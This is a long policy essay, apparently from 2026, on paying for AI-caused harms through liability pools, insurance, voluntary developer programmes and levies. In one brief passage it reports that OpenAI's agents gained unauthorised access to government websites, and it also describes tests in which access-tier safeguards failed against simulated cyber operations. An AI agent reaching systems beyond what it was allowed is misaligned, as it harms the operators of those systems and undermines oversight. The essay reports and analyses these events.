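A $16 billion pool costs each of 95 reactors about $168 million. If six AI developers shared the same pool, each would owe about $2.7 billion, or $3.2 billion if the one that caused the accident had already gone bankrupt. The largest developers could probably afford this. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says these developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and have the cash for it.

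Larger disasters would soon exhaust the six firms' ability to pay. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, or about $21 billion per firm. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, or about $2.7 trillion per firm, which no company could pay. A pool of AI developers could therefore cover an accident on the scale of Fukushima, perhaps with difficulty, but it couldn't compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

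Several members might also suffer losses at once. A nuclear accident damages one plant, and most of the others can keep selling electricity to pay their premiums. But AI developers use similar training methods, so the same trick might defeat several companies' safeguards at about the same time. A disaster could also frighten investors and customers away from the whole industry just as the retrospective premiums fell due. Collecting some of the money in advance would help, because the pool would rely less on payments from companies in trouble. Letting members pay in annual instalments would help too, though victims would wait longer.

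Governments can add a further layer of compensation. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country where the accident happened provides at least another €500 million, and the member states together provide at least €300 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes this as a sign that private insurance alone can't cover losses on a nuclear scale. For AI, however, a public layer would put part of the bill back on taxpayers.

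An advantage of a small pool is that each AI developer would have much more reason to find out what its rivals were doing. One of six developers would bear about 17 per cent of the shared cost of another's accident, whereas an operator with one of the 95 reactors bears about 1 per cent.

### Three proposals for AI

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the nuclear model most closely and would require developers to carry insurance. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) would make developers cover one another's unpaid damages. The third proposal is a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

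| | Trout | Friedman | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay, or another set threshold | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Must victims prove carelessness? | No | Depends on existing law | No |
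| Limit on liability | Yes, well above what developers could be expected to pay | None proposed | None mentioned |
| Who pays if the developer can't? | Its insurer, up to the limit | All other frontier developers | Any other frontier developer involved in making the model |

Trout's main reason for limiting liability is that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited cover. He also doubts that liability far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would reduce their activity instead. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. This reduces litigation, as channelling does for nuclear plants.

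Compulsory insurance would also counter what Trout calls a form of the winner's curse. The developer that most underestimates a danger will probably spend the least on precautions and release its models soonest, so the market tends to reward bad judgement about risk. A premium makes that developer pay according to an insurer's estimate instead of its own. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, because they would have too little data on past disasters to set premiums otherwise. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private layer of insurance for nuclear plants, sends engineers to inspect the plants.

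But this insurance hardly exists. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times, a tenth of what each nuclear site must buy. Lewin-Smith said that cover on the scale the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, and Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that government policy should reverse this trend. A law that required $200 billion of insurance today would in effect ban frontier development.

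Trout expected insurers to pool their resources, which would create a monopoly, and he suggested regulating premiums or letting developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), written with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, he now argues for a mutual that would also enforce standards, review accidents and pay for joint safety research. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI risks, so he has both experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

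Insurers would also need a clear definition of what they cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Inspectors can measure a release of radiation, but there is much more room to argue about whether an AI incident "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

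Friedman's pool would not need an insurer. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which the remaining insurance companies pay the claims of one that has failed. The responsible developer would normally have to spend all its own money first, so it couldn't leave the whole bill to its rivals. Each rival would then pay according to its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

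These figures, like the number of models a company has released, measure size better than danger. Friedman wants a safer developer to owe less, so the formula would need a factor that reflects how careful a developer is, such as the results of independent audits.

The pool also depends on courts finding developers liable. If they rarely do, rivals will have few unpaid damages to cover and little reason to watch one another. Friedman acknowledges this, and it means his proposal would work better alongside strict liability than in place of it.

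Under Friedman's proposal, rival developers would watch one another by agreeing on safety practices and audits, much as nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through their own institute. Six competitors meeting to set safety rules could also agree to release products more slowly, or set standards that newcomers can't afford. Friedman thinks competition law would allow genuine cooperation on safety, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, rejected such exemptions at a hearing on 30 September 2026. "No to them colluding any further", he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A narrower exemption might meet part of his objection if it covered only audits and reports of dangerous incidents, and required a regulator to attend the meetings.

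The Future of Life Institute's bill focuses on making developers liable. It would apply to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. If one frontier developer trained a model and another modified it, they would be jointly and severally liable, as polluters generally are under Superfund, and would divide the cost in proportion to their contribution to the harm. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and a developer could not shift its liability to them by contract.

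The high threshold keeps small claims out, so the break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not qualify. The bill's summary mentions neither a pool nor compulsory insurance. In the example of the $20 billion developer and the $100 billion accident, victims could win their case much more easily, but $80 billion of their losses would still go uncompensated.

### Open models and the Fortune criticisms

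In *Strict liability is gaining traction* (October 2026), Fortune's AI editor, Kahn, warned that the idea might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The concern about open-source AI is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a company that released one would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had modified. The company can't recall the model or see who is using it, so it can't reduce the risk after release, and an insurer would struggle to set a premium. Supporters can fairly reply that this is a reason to think harder before releasing a dangerous model. The bill also exempts universities, and its computing threshold excludes most small developers.

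Another way to treat small developers is to follow Price-Anderson, which exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums and requires much less private insurance for them. The federal government covers the rest, up to a limit of $560 million. A similar rule would protect small AI developers at taxpayers' expense, but it would not solve the problem if a small developer released a model as dangerous as a large one's.

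Open models are also one reason strict liability might not work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for an AI agent can already be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised it and the user. Responsibility is even harder to assign when a business builds on an open model. If the model's developer is abroad and ignores American courts, victims may have nobody to sue. A pool could agree to cover such losses, but its members would then be paying for losses involving the model of a competitor they could not influence.

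If developers bear all the liability, they may move into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for whatever a hospital's software supplier does with its model may prefer to sell hospital software itself, where it controls the safeguards. Trout's proposal for exclusive liability could have this effect. He cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that users can do less to prevent it as models act more independently. That supports making the developer solely liable for an agent that works unsupervised for hours. The argument is weaker for a tool that a doctor checks at every step, where the supplier should perhaps bear part of the cost.

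Another objection, from Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), is that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is serious for everyday injuries, for which many people already have health or accident insurance, but weaker for catastrophes that no ordinary policy could cover.

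### The political debate in autumn 2026

Liability gained unexpected supporters after the summer's break-ins. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also wants developers to be liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The nuclear industry is subject to both, since the NRC licenses reactors and enforces their insurance requirements.

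Much of the new legislation stops short of strict liability. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they failed to use reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agents could hack. Users would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Under the bill, Hugging Face and OpenAI would still have to argue over whether it was reasonable to run the test with fewer safeguards. On 7 October a House Democrat published a separate draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

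Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. Victims must still prove that the system caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. Neither California's law nor the Hawley–Murphy bill deals with the judgment-proof problem, so victims of a bankrupt developer could win in court and still receive only a fraction of what it owed them.

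## Voluntary programmes run by the developers

Laws and lawsuits can take years, but a developer can start paying for defence as soon as it decides to. This speed is central to the developers' case for voluntary programmes, because they learn what a new model can do before anyone else and expect rivals to catch up soon. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI calls the time before attackers get such tools the "defender's window".

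A levy would probably have come too late. Congress passed Superfund about two years after the Love Canal emergency. By contrast, Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when the company announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more eight weeks later.

Developers also control the tool that defenders need. A government with $100 million to spend in April couldn't have bought Mythos for its water companies unless Anthropic agreed to sell it. Jim Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software and received some of Anthropic's money. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) argues that the best security tools used to be a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and that maintainers will adopt AI tools widely only if they are free. He also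 says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who had been sceptical, now finds some AI-written patches "pretty good".

The OpenAI Foundation makes a broader argument from history. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until insulated wires, circuit breakers and safety codes made it safe. This is a good argument for spending on resilience, but a weaker one for leaving the spending to developers, because his account also credits independent testing bodies and public investment.

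### What the developers have promised

| Programme | Amount | Form | Recipients | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million, plus $4 million | Credits, plus cash | About 200 organisations by June 2026; the cash went to open-source bodies | Anthropic |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software | Anthropic |
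| Anthropic's programme for state and local government | Up to $15 million | Credits | American state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Anthropic |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme | More than $130 million in its first grants | Cash | Organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | The foundation |
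| Joint open-source grants | $12.5 million | Cash | Open-source projects | Two Linux Foundation programmes |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Cash | Independent researchers | The Frontier Model Forum |

Access credits are free or discounted use of a developer's own models, which the developer counts at a stated dollar value. Glasswing's credits were meant to cover a trial period with no fixed end date. After that, participants pay $25 per million tokens they send to Mythos and $125 per million it produces. Tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure use. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two security programmes at the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

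Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund in August. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund gives grants for patching widely used projects, automating such work and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic also offers smaller governments up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

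OpenAI's first cybersecurity grant programme, in 2023, offered $1 million. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, the company offered the affected states and utilities up to another $1 million in free credits and technical help. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion and set a target of using it within six months. The United States came first, with partner countries to follow. OpenAI is also training state and local defenders through a non-profit centre that already shares information about cyberattacks with thousands of public bodies.

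The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has made by far the largest pledge, at $25 billion, but the money is for curing diseases as well as AI resilience and will be spent over an unspecified period. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion in the following year across all its programmes, including jobs and community projects. The first $130 million for resilience is about 0.5% of the pledge, and some of it will go to studying how AI affects children. The foundation can at least change direction quickly. Taylor's March list of priorities for the resilience programme left out cybersecurity, but Zaremba's plans a few months later included it.

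Google, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the $12.5 million of joint grants in March 2026, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Linux Foundation (2026) named seven donors, but Google owns one of them and Microsoft another, so the money came from five companies. Meta was not among them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. Google and Microsoft were already leading members of Alpha-Omega, and Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* also mentions the company's older programmes for finding and fixing bugs.

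The AI Safety Fund, which is older, mainly pays independent researchers to test and evaluate models. Their work may prevent some harm, but it doesn't patch anybody's software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, launched the fund in October 2023 with money from those four companies and several philanthropists.

### Credits and cash

Most of what the companies have promised is access to their own products. Anthropic's three credit programmes total $150 million. Its cash gifts include Glasswing's $4 million and $1.5 million over two years for the Python Software Foundation, which supports a popular programming language (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's share of the joint grants might add $2.5 million, but it announced Glasswing's $2.5 million for the same two Linux Foundation programmes only three weeks later, so this could be the same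 money. Either way, cash makes up at most 5 per cent of the total. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who check Anthropic's findings and the engineers it has promised to send to infrastructure operators.

OpenAI's $1 billion is also mostly access to its own products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it simply as credit towards those products, though OpenAI says it also covers training, technical support and partnerships.

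Credits can cost the giver much less than their stated value. Suppose that running a model costs 40 per cent of its list price, which leaves a margin of 60 per cent. This margin is an assumption made for the example and doesn't come from OpenAI. The cost of a $1 billion commitment then depends on how the developer provides the access:

| Arrangement | Use at list price | Defenders pay | Cost of running the model | Developer's net position |
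|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access, with no lost sales | $1 billion | Nothing | $400 million | Loses $400 million |
| Free access that displaces paying customers | $1 billion | Nothing | $400 million | $1 billion worse off than if it had sold the access |
| Half-price access, with the discount counted as the gift | $2 billion | $1 billion | $800 million | Gains $200 million |

In the second case the developer gives up $1 billion of sales and saves nothing on running costs, so the gift costs its full stated value. This could happen if computing power is scarce. In the third case the developer makes money from the gift, assuming the defenders wouldn't have paid full price. OpenAI describes most of its access as "subsidized" rather than free, so it may be using a mixture of these arrangements. Unused credits cost the developer nothing.

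The list price can also overstate what a recipient gains. A week after announcing the $1 billion, OpenAI offered every American government body half-price use until the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says the discount includes its standard service for cyber defenders. A city given use with a list price of $1 million would save only $500,000 if it could already buy that use at half price.

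Some defenders mainly need the tool. A credit may be nearly as useful as cash to a team that has good engineers but can't afford to scan millions of lines of old code. But credits can't pay wages. At $125 an hour, the rate IBM and Red Hat assumed for patching, Glasswing's $4 million in cash would pay for 32,000 hours of work, or about 16 people for a year. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many utilities also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

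The labour needed to review findings can limit what a free tool achieves. Anthropic's models find possible flaws in open-source software much faster than people can review them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl 45 reports at once, avoids this queue by sending findings to maintainers without human review. Security experts tested an early version by examining 97 findings it had rated as serious. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

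That is a good result, but maintainers now have to do the checking that Anthropic's staff used to do, so Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with the serious security reports they receive. A project run by one exhausted volunteer probably needs help more, but would get less from the scanner.

### Use and results by November 2026

Defenders have used Glasswing heavily. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times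 higher.

Patching has been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches released, about 7 per cent of the flaws found, though this too is probably an undercount.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 217 of the almost 38,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's public list were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Those numbers make Glasswing look worse than it is, because Anthropic had reported only a fraction of the list to maintainers, who had patched about 12 per cent of what they received. The list is also incomplete, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that it hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

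OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November, reports use by some large public bodies. It says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, that the EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and that Poland's cyber-response team found six in a make of network equipment. Fixes are available for all ten. These results are useful, but they don't show how much of the $1 billion has reached American water companies and small banks.

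NATO's usage gives some idea of how ambitious the six-month target is. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for text sent to Mythos, NATO's busiest month would be worth $7.5 million. OpenAI would need about 22 users consuming that much every month to reach $1 billion in six months. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's prices differ and generated text usually costs more than text sent in. But most organisations OpenAI wants to help are far smaller than NATO.

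### The response to Heartbleed

The technology industry had already tried voluntary funding after an earlier security scare. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, but only a few people maintained it. Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and about a dozen large companies each pledged roughly $100,000 a year to it for three years.

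This supports the developers' claim that voluntary money can arrive quickly, but sustaining it was harder. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, the researcher who blogs as sarahbmyers calls the initiative a stopgap that depended on the companies' generosity. She says the money came in moments of crisis and was never enough for such complex code. In 2020 the initiative's work passed to the Open Source Security Foundation, which now helps to manage the $12.5 million of joint grants.

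The initiative therefore left behind an institution that could take donations in the next crisis, but it didn't give open-source software a reliable income. Twelve years after Heartbleed, nearly half of the critical projects in the survey described earlier still had only one or two maintainers. The joint grants of 2026 are only about three times as large as the original pledges of about $4 million, although the flood of AI-generated reports affects hundreds of projects and Heartbleed affected one.

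AI developers have a stronger commercial reason to keep giving than the Heartbleed donors had, because they can give away something they sell. That may make their programmes last longer, but it also makes defenders more dependent on the developers.

### Dependence on one supplier

A utility that relies on free access for its security may find it hard to stop scanning when the credits run out, because each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed. Suppose it sends Mythos a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million in return. At Anthropic's prices that costs $37,500 a month, so a $100,000 credit would last less than three months.

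Developers can reply that a patch keeps working after the credits run out, and that defenders can still change supplier. OpenAI has published the design of its system for finding and fixing flaws so that others can adapt it. Free use can also help customers bargain better. Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, said that studying its use of tokens would help it "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

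That is more convincing for NATO, which has specialists who can compare suppliers, than for a small water company. The small company would be safer if it could spend its grant on any developer's model, or on an engineer. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for large security projects. Such a body could give small companies that choice if developers funded it in cash.

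### Who gets access

Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, and the first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic chose later partners largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it does little for a small hospital that uses unusual software.

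The developers' main reply is that open access would help attackers. Since August, Anthropic has tried to reduce that risk by putting Mythos inside other companies' security products, so that a hospital can receive a suggested patch without being able to ask the model for an attack. In October the company replaced Glasswing with three levels of access, the lowest of which is open to maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws.

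Anthropic tested these levels on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. At the lowest level, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point. At the next level, for companies that test networks by attacking them with permission, they blocked none and the model succeeded in 34, about as often as with no safeguards. The lowest level therefore seems fairly safe to open widely. Safety above that level depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic approves and how well those users protect their accounts.

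Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each applicant for the highest level of access, which covers systems such as power grids and flight control. This may reassure American officials, but it also gives them a say in which foreign power companies can test their defences with the best tool. A public fund would also have to ration access, but it could publish its criteria and hear appeals.

### Withdrawal of access

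A developer can also withdraw its help. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic unexpectedly suspended access to its two newest models for all Glasswing partners on 12 June 2026, and said it was working with the US government to restore it. Mythos 5 was available again by August, but in the meantime any partner that had planned its repairs around the model would have had to find another tool or wait.

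Developers have good reason to keep this power, because they may need to cut off access immediately if someone steals a partner's account or a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Promising never to do so would be reckless, but developers could agree to give notice when they end a programme for commercial reasons, and to pay for a substitute when they suspend a model for safety. Cash doesn't carry the same risk. The Linux Foundation, for example, can keep spending the grants it has received even if Anthropic switches off Mythos.

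## The case against charging developers in particular

Opponents of a compulsory charge think developers owe no more towards society's defences than other companies do, so they would keep the voluntary programmes, which let each developer decide how much to give. Many of their arguments come from economists writing about pollution or from critics of other AI rules, so some need adapting before they apply to a levy.

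### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, attacked the usual case for taxing polluters by pointing out that harm is reciprocal. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so a court has to consider which harm is worse as well as who made the noise.

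In another of his examples, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop the smoke for $90, but the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. If the government taxes the factory $100 a year for the smoke, the factory will pay the $90 to stop it, and society will have spent $90 on a problem it could have solved for $40.

If the factory and its neighbours could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the $40 solution no matter who was legally responsible. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists paid most attention to this part of Coase's argument, although most of his paper deals with a world where bargaining is costly. Bargaining over AI is costly too, because a developer can't negotiate with every hospital that runs old software. It therefore matters whom the law makes responsible.

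The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them and running the system (Posner 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). The law should therefore place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money.

The company that wrote the software is probably the party best placed to prevent many cyberattacks. One careful programmer can prevent a flaw that thousands of operators would otherwise have to patch. But software makers have often released products first and fixed them later, which was tolerable while attackers were slow. CSIS reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Software makers also have little legal reason to change. SolarWinds, for instance, escaped liability for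 a 2020 attack that spread through its software. CSIS wants the government to decide whether makers of insecure software should be liable, as makers of unsafe cars are.

In other cases, an operator that neglected its own security could have prevented the harm most cheaply. A data breach cost the credit agency Equifax about $1.8 billion on CSIS's lower figures, including $1 billion of security improvements that a court ordered afterwards. If AI developers paid such bills, a company in Equifax's position would have less reason to improve its security before an attack.

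Coase argued that if a factory is taxed for all its smoke damage, people will move in next door without considering that their arrival raises its tax bill. He concluded that a government that taxed the factory should tax the residents as well. Similarly, a fund that paid for every patch might encourage software companies to write careless code.

Supporters of a fund can reply that one party can pay while another does the work. In the smoke example, the government could collect $40 from the factory and spend it on the neighbours' precautions. A levy could also pay open-source maintainers, who may be able to fix their code more cheaply than anyone else but have no money to do it. Making a volunteer liable would be more likely to end the project than improve it. Coase and Calabresi's argument therefore doesn't rule out a fund, but it limits what the fund should buy. The fund should pay for shared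 code that has no company behind it, while commercial software makers and careless operators continue to bear their own costs.

Sometimes the developer can prevent harm at the lowest cost. It can warn maintainers before it releases a model, or block an attacker's request once instead of leaving thousands of operators to defend themselves separately. It is also the only party that can contain its own experiments. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in the United States and Australia. Those incidents are hard to reconcile with Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's argument that same month that AI labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes new AI regulations but thinks labs that can't contain their experiments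 should shut down.

An article from the Cato Institute uses similar reasoning to argue that carmakers should pay for car accidents, because they are better placed than drivers to reduce the costs and insure against them. By analogy, a hospital shouldn't pay for software flaws it can't judge. But the analogy doesn't show whether the software's maker or the AI developer should pay instead.

To decide who could prevent AI-assisted attacks most cheaply, lawmakers would need to know what careful coding, faster patching and better safeguards each cost, and the answer would differ between attacks. Posner criticises Calabresi for condemning the existing negligence system without studying how it worked in practice. Anyone who names a single cheapest avoider for all AI-assisted attacks risks the same mistake.

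### Help for defenders

A corrective charge should reflect a model's net effect on other people. If a release forced some people to spend $150 million on repairs but prevented attacks that would have cost others $200 million, the net external benefit would be $50 million. An economist who looked only at that total would recommend a subsidy. A charge might also reduce defence by making it more expensive. A utility that spends $37,500 a month scanning its code with Mythos would pay another $3,750 a month if the government imposed a 10 per cent charge and Anthropic passed all of it on.

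Saxe, a long-time security practitioner, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Long before modern AI, testers his employers hired to break into their networks succeeded alarmingly often. Attackers therefore already had plenty of ways in, and newly discovered flaws add little to their advantage. If a shortage of such flaws had been holding attackers back, he reasons, AI would have caused an obvious surge in breaches by now, and he sees none. Defenders have always lacked staff, and he hopes companies will eventually have a hundred AI agents finding and fixing flaws for each human security engineer.

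Saxe was objecting to restrictions on Mythos, not to a levy, and he says he would support locking down a model if the evidence changed. CSIS is more pessimistic and calls a rise in cyberattacks a net negative, even though security companies and organisations with access to the best models will do relatively well. It says AI could multiply the losses from attacks, which already run to hundreds of millions of dollars for some companies. CSIS's view is mostly a forecast, whereas Saxe relies on what defenders have seen so far.

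The evidence from 2026 is therefore mixed. Attackers are exploiting flaws faster and defenders are finding more of them, but if Saxe is right, successful attacks have not surged.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the external costs are small. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so attackers may not yet have had much use of the best tools. Some intrusions also go unnoticed, as Saxe acknowledges, although he thinks a large surge would be visible. And the calm may be partly due to extra work by maintainers and operators. Their hours are a cost even if every attack fails, and one that a levy is meant to share.

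Supporters of a charge can also argue that only benefits to outsiders, such as safer browsing for Firefox users after Mozilla's repairs, should count when calculating external effects. A bank that pays Anthropic to scan its code has bought the benefit, so that benefit doesn't offset harm to others. Similarly, a factory that sells medicine must still pay for any solvent it spills into a river.

If those outside benefits exceeded the outside costs, and delaying a release would not change that, there would be no case for a charge meant to discourage the release. The evidence doesn't yet show that both conditions hold. Even if it did, the benefits and costs would fall on different people. Firefox users who benefit from better security don't pay curl's maintainers for their lost weekends, so the maintainers could still claim compensation under the polluter-pays principle. At a minimum, the argument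 is a reason to exempt defensive uses of AI from any charge.

### Paying from general taxation

Governments pay for armies and police from general taxation, without a special charge on industries that make crime easier. They could pay for shared cyber defence and disease surveillance the same way. The US government already protects critical infrastructure, sets security standards and warns of threats, and CSIS recommends that it do more. AI developers would contribute through the taxes that all companies pay, and a legislature that wanted a larger share of their profits could tax profits directly.

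General taxation spreads the cost widely. A $1 billion annual programme would cost each of roughly 130 million American households less than $8, but would cost each of six developers about $167 million. Economists usually prefer a low tax on many people to a high charge on a few, because it distorts fewer decisions. General taxation also avoids the expense of deciding who counts as a frontier developer, measuring what each one owes and hearing their appeals. Coase thought governments should include such costs when they compare policies, along with the cost of switching to a new system. A legislature can also move general revenue from software security to biosecurity when the threat changes, which is harder with a levy whose proceeds are reserved by law for one purpose.

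This is a serious objection to a levy that charges by a simple formula, because such a levy mainly serves to raise money, and general taxation can do that. Supporters can still argue that it would be unfair to charge people who never use AI for a hazard from which developers profit. Calabresi's approach leaves room for this kind of argument. Hackney (2014) explains in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* that Calabresi treated justice as a limit on the search for the cheapest solution, though he said little about what justice requires.

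There is also the practical difficulty that a government able to pay may choose not to. Superfund still had a long backlog of sites after it came to rely on general revenue, though it might have had one even if the taxes on industry had continued. Defences funded from general revenue have to compete every year with schools, pensions and tax cuts, and the volunteers who maintain software have little political influence.

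People all over the world use curl, so every government has some reason to wait for another to fund it. A levy on developers with customers in many countries would avoid part of this problem, because they would pass some of the cost on to foreign users through higher prices.

General taxation gives developers no reason to delay a risky release, because taxpayers cover the emergency repairs. It could therefore replace a levy meant only to raise money, but not a charge meant to encourage care. To reject both the levy and the charge on economic grounds, an opponent has to show that governments will fund the defence and that the models do outsiders no net harm. Showing this would still leave the question of fairness open.

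### Competition, open models and relocation

A badly designed levy could protect the largest developers from competition. A flat charge of $100 million a year would take 0.5 per cent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but all the revenue of a company with $100 million. Established developers might welcome such a charge because it would keep newcomers out.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, already suspects AI companies of using safety rules in this way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson responded on 15 September, without naming Anthropic, that companies lobbying for both new regulations and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge"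 (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as his personal opinion.

Fladgate also attributes to Ferguson a warning about "moat digging", meaning creating a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. The headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes the phrase to the Trump administration. In both accounts, the phrase refers to the exemption from competition law. A levy differs because it would make established companies pay and wouldn't require them to coordinate.

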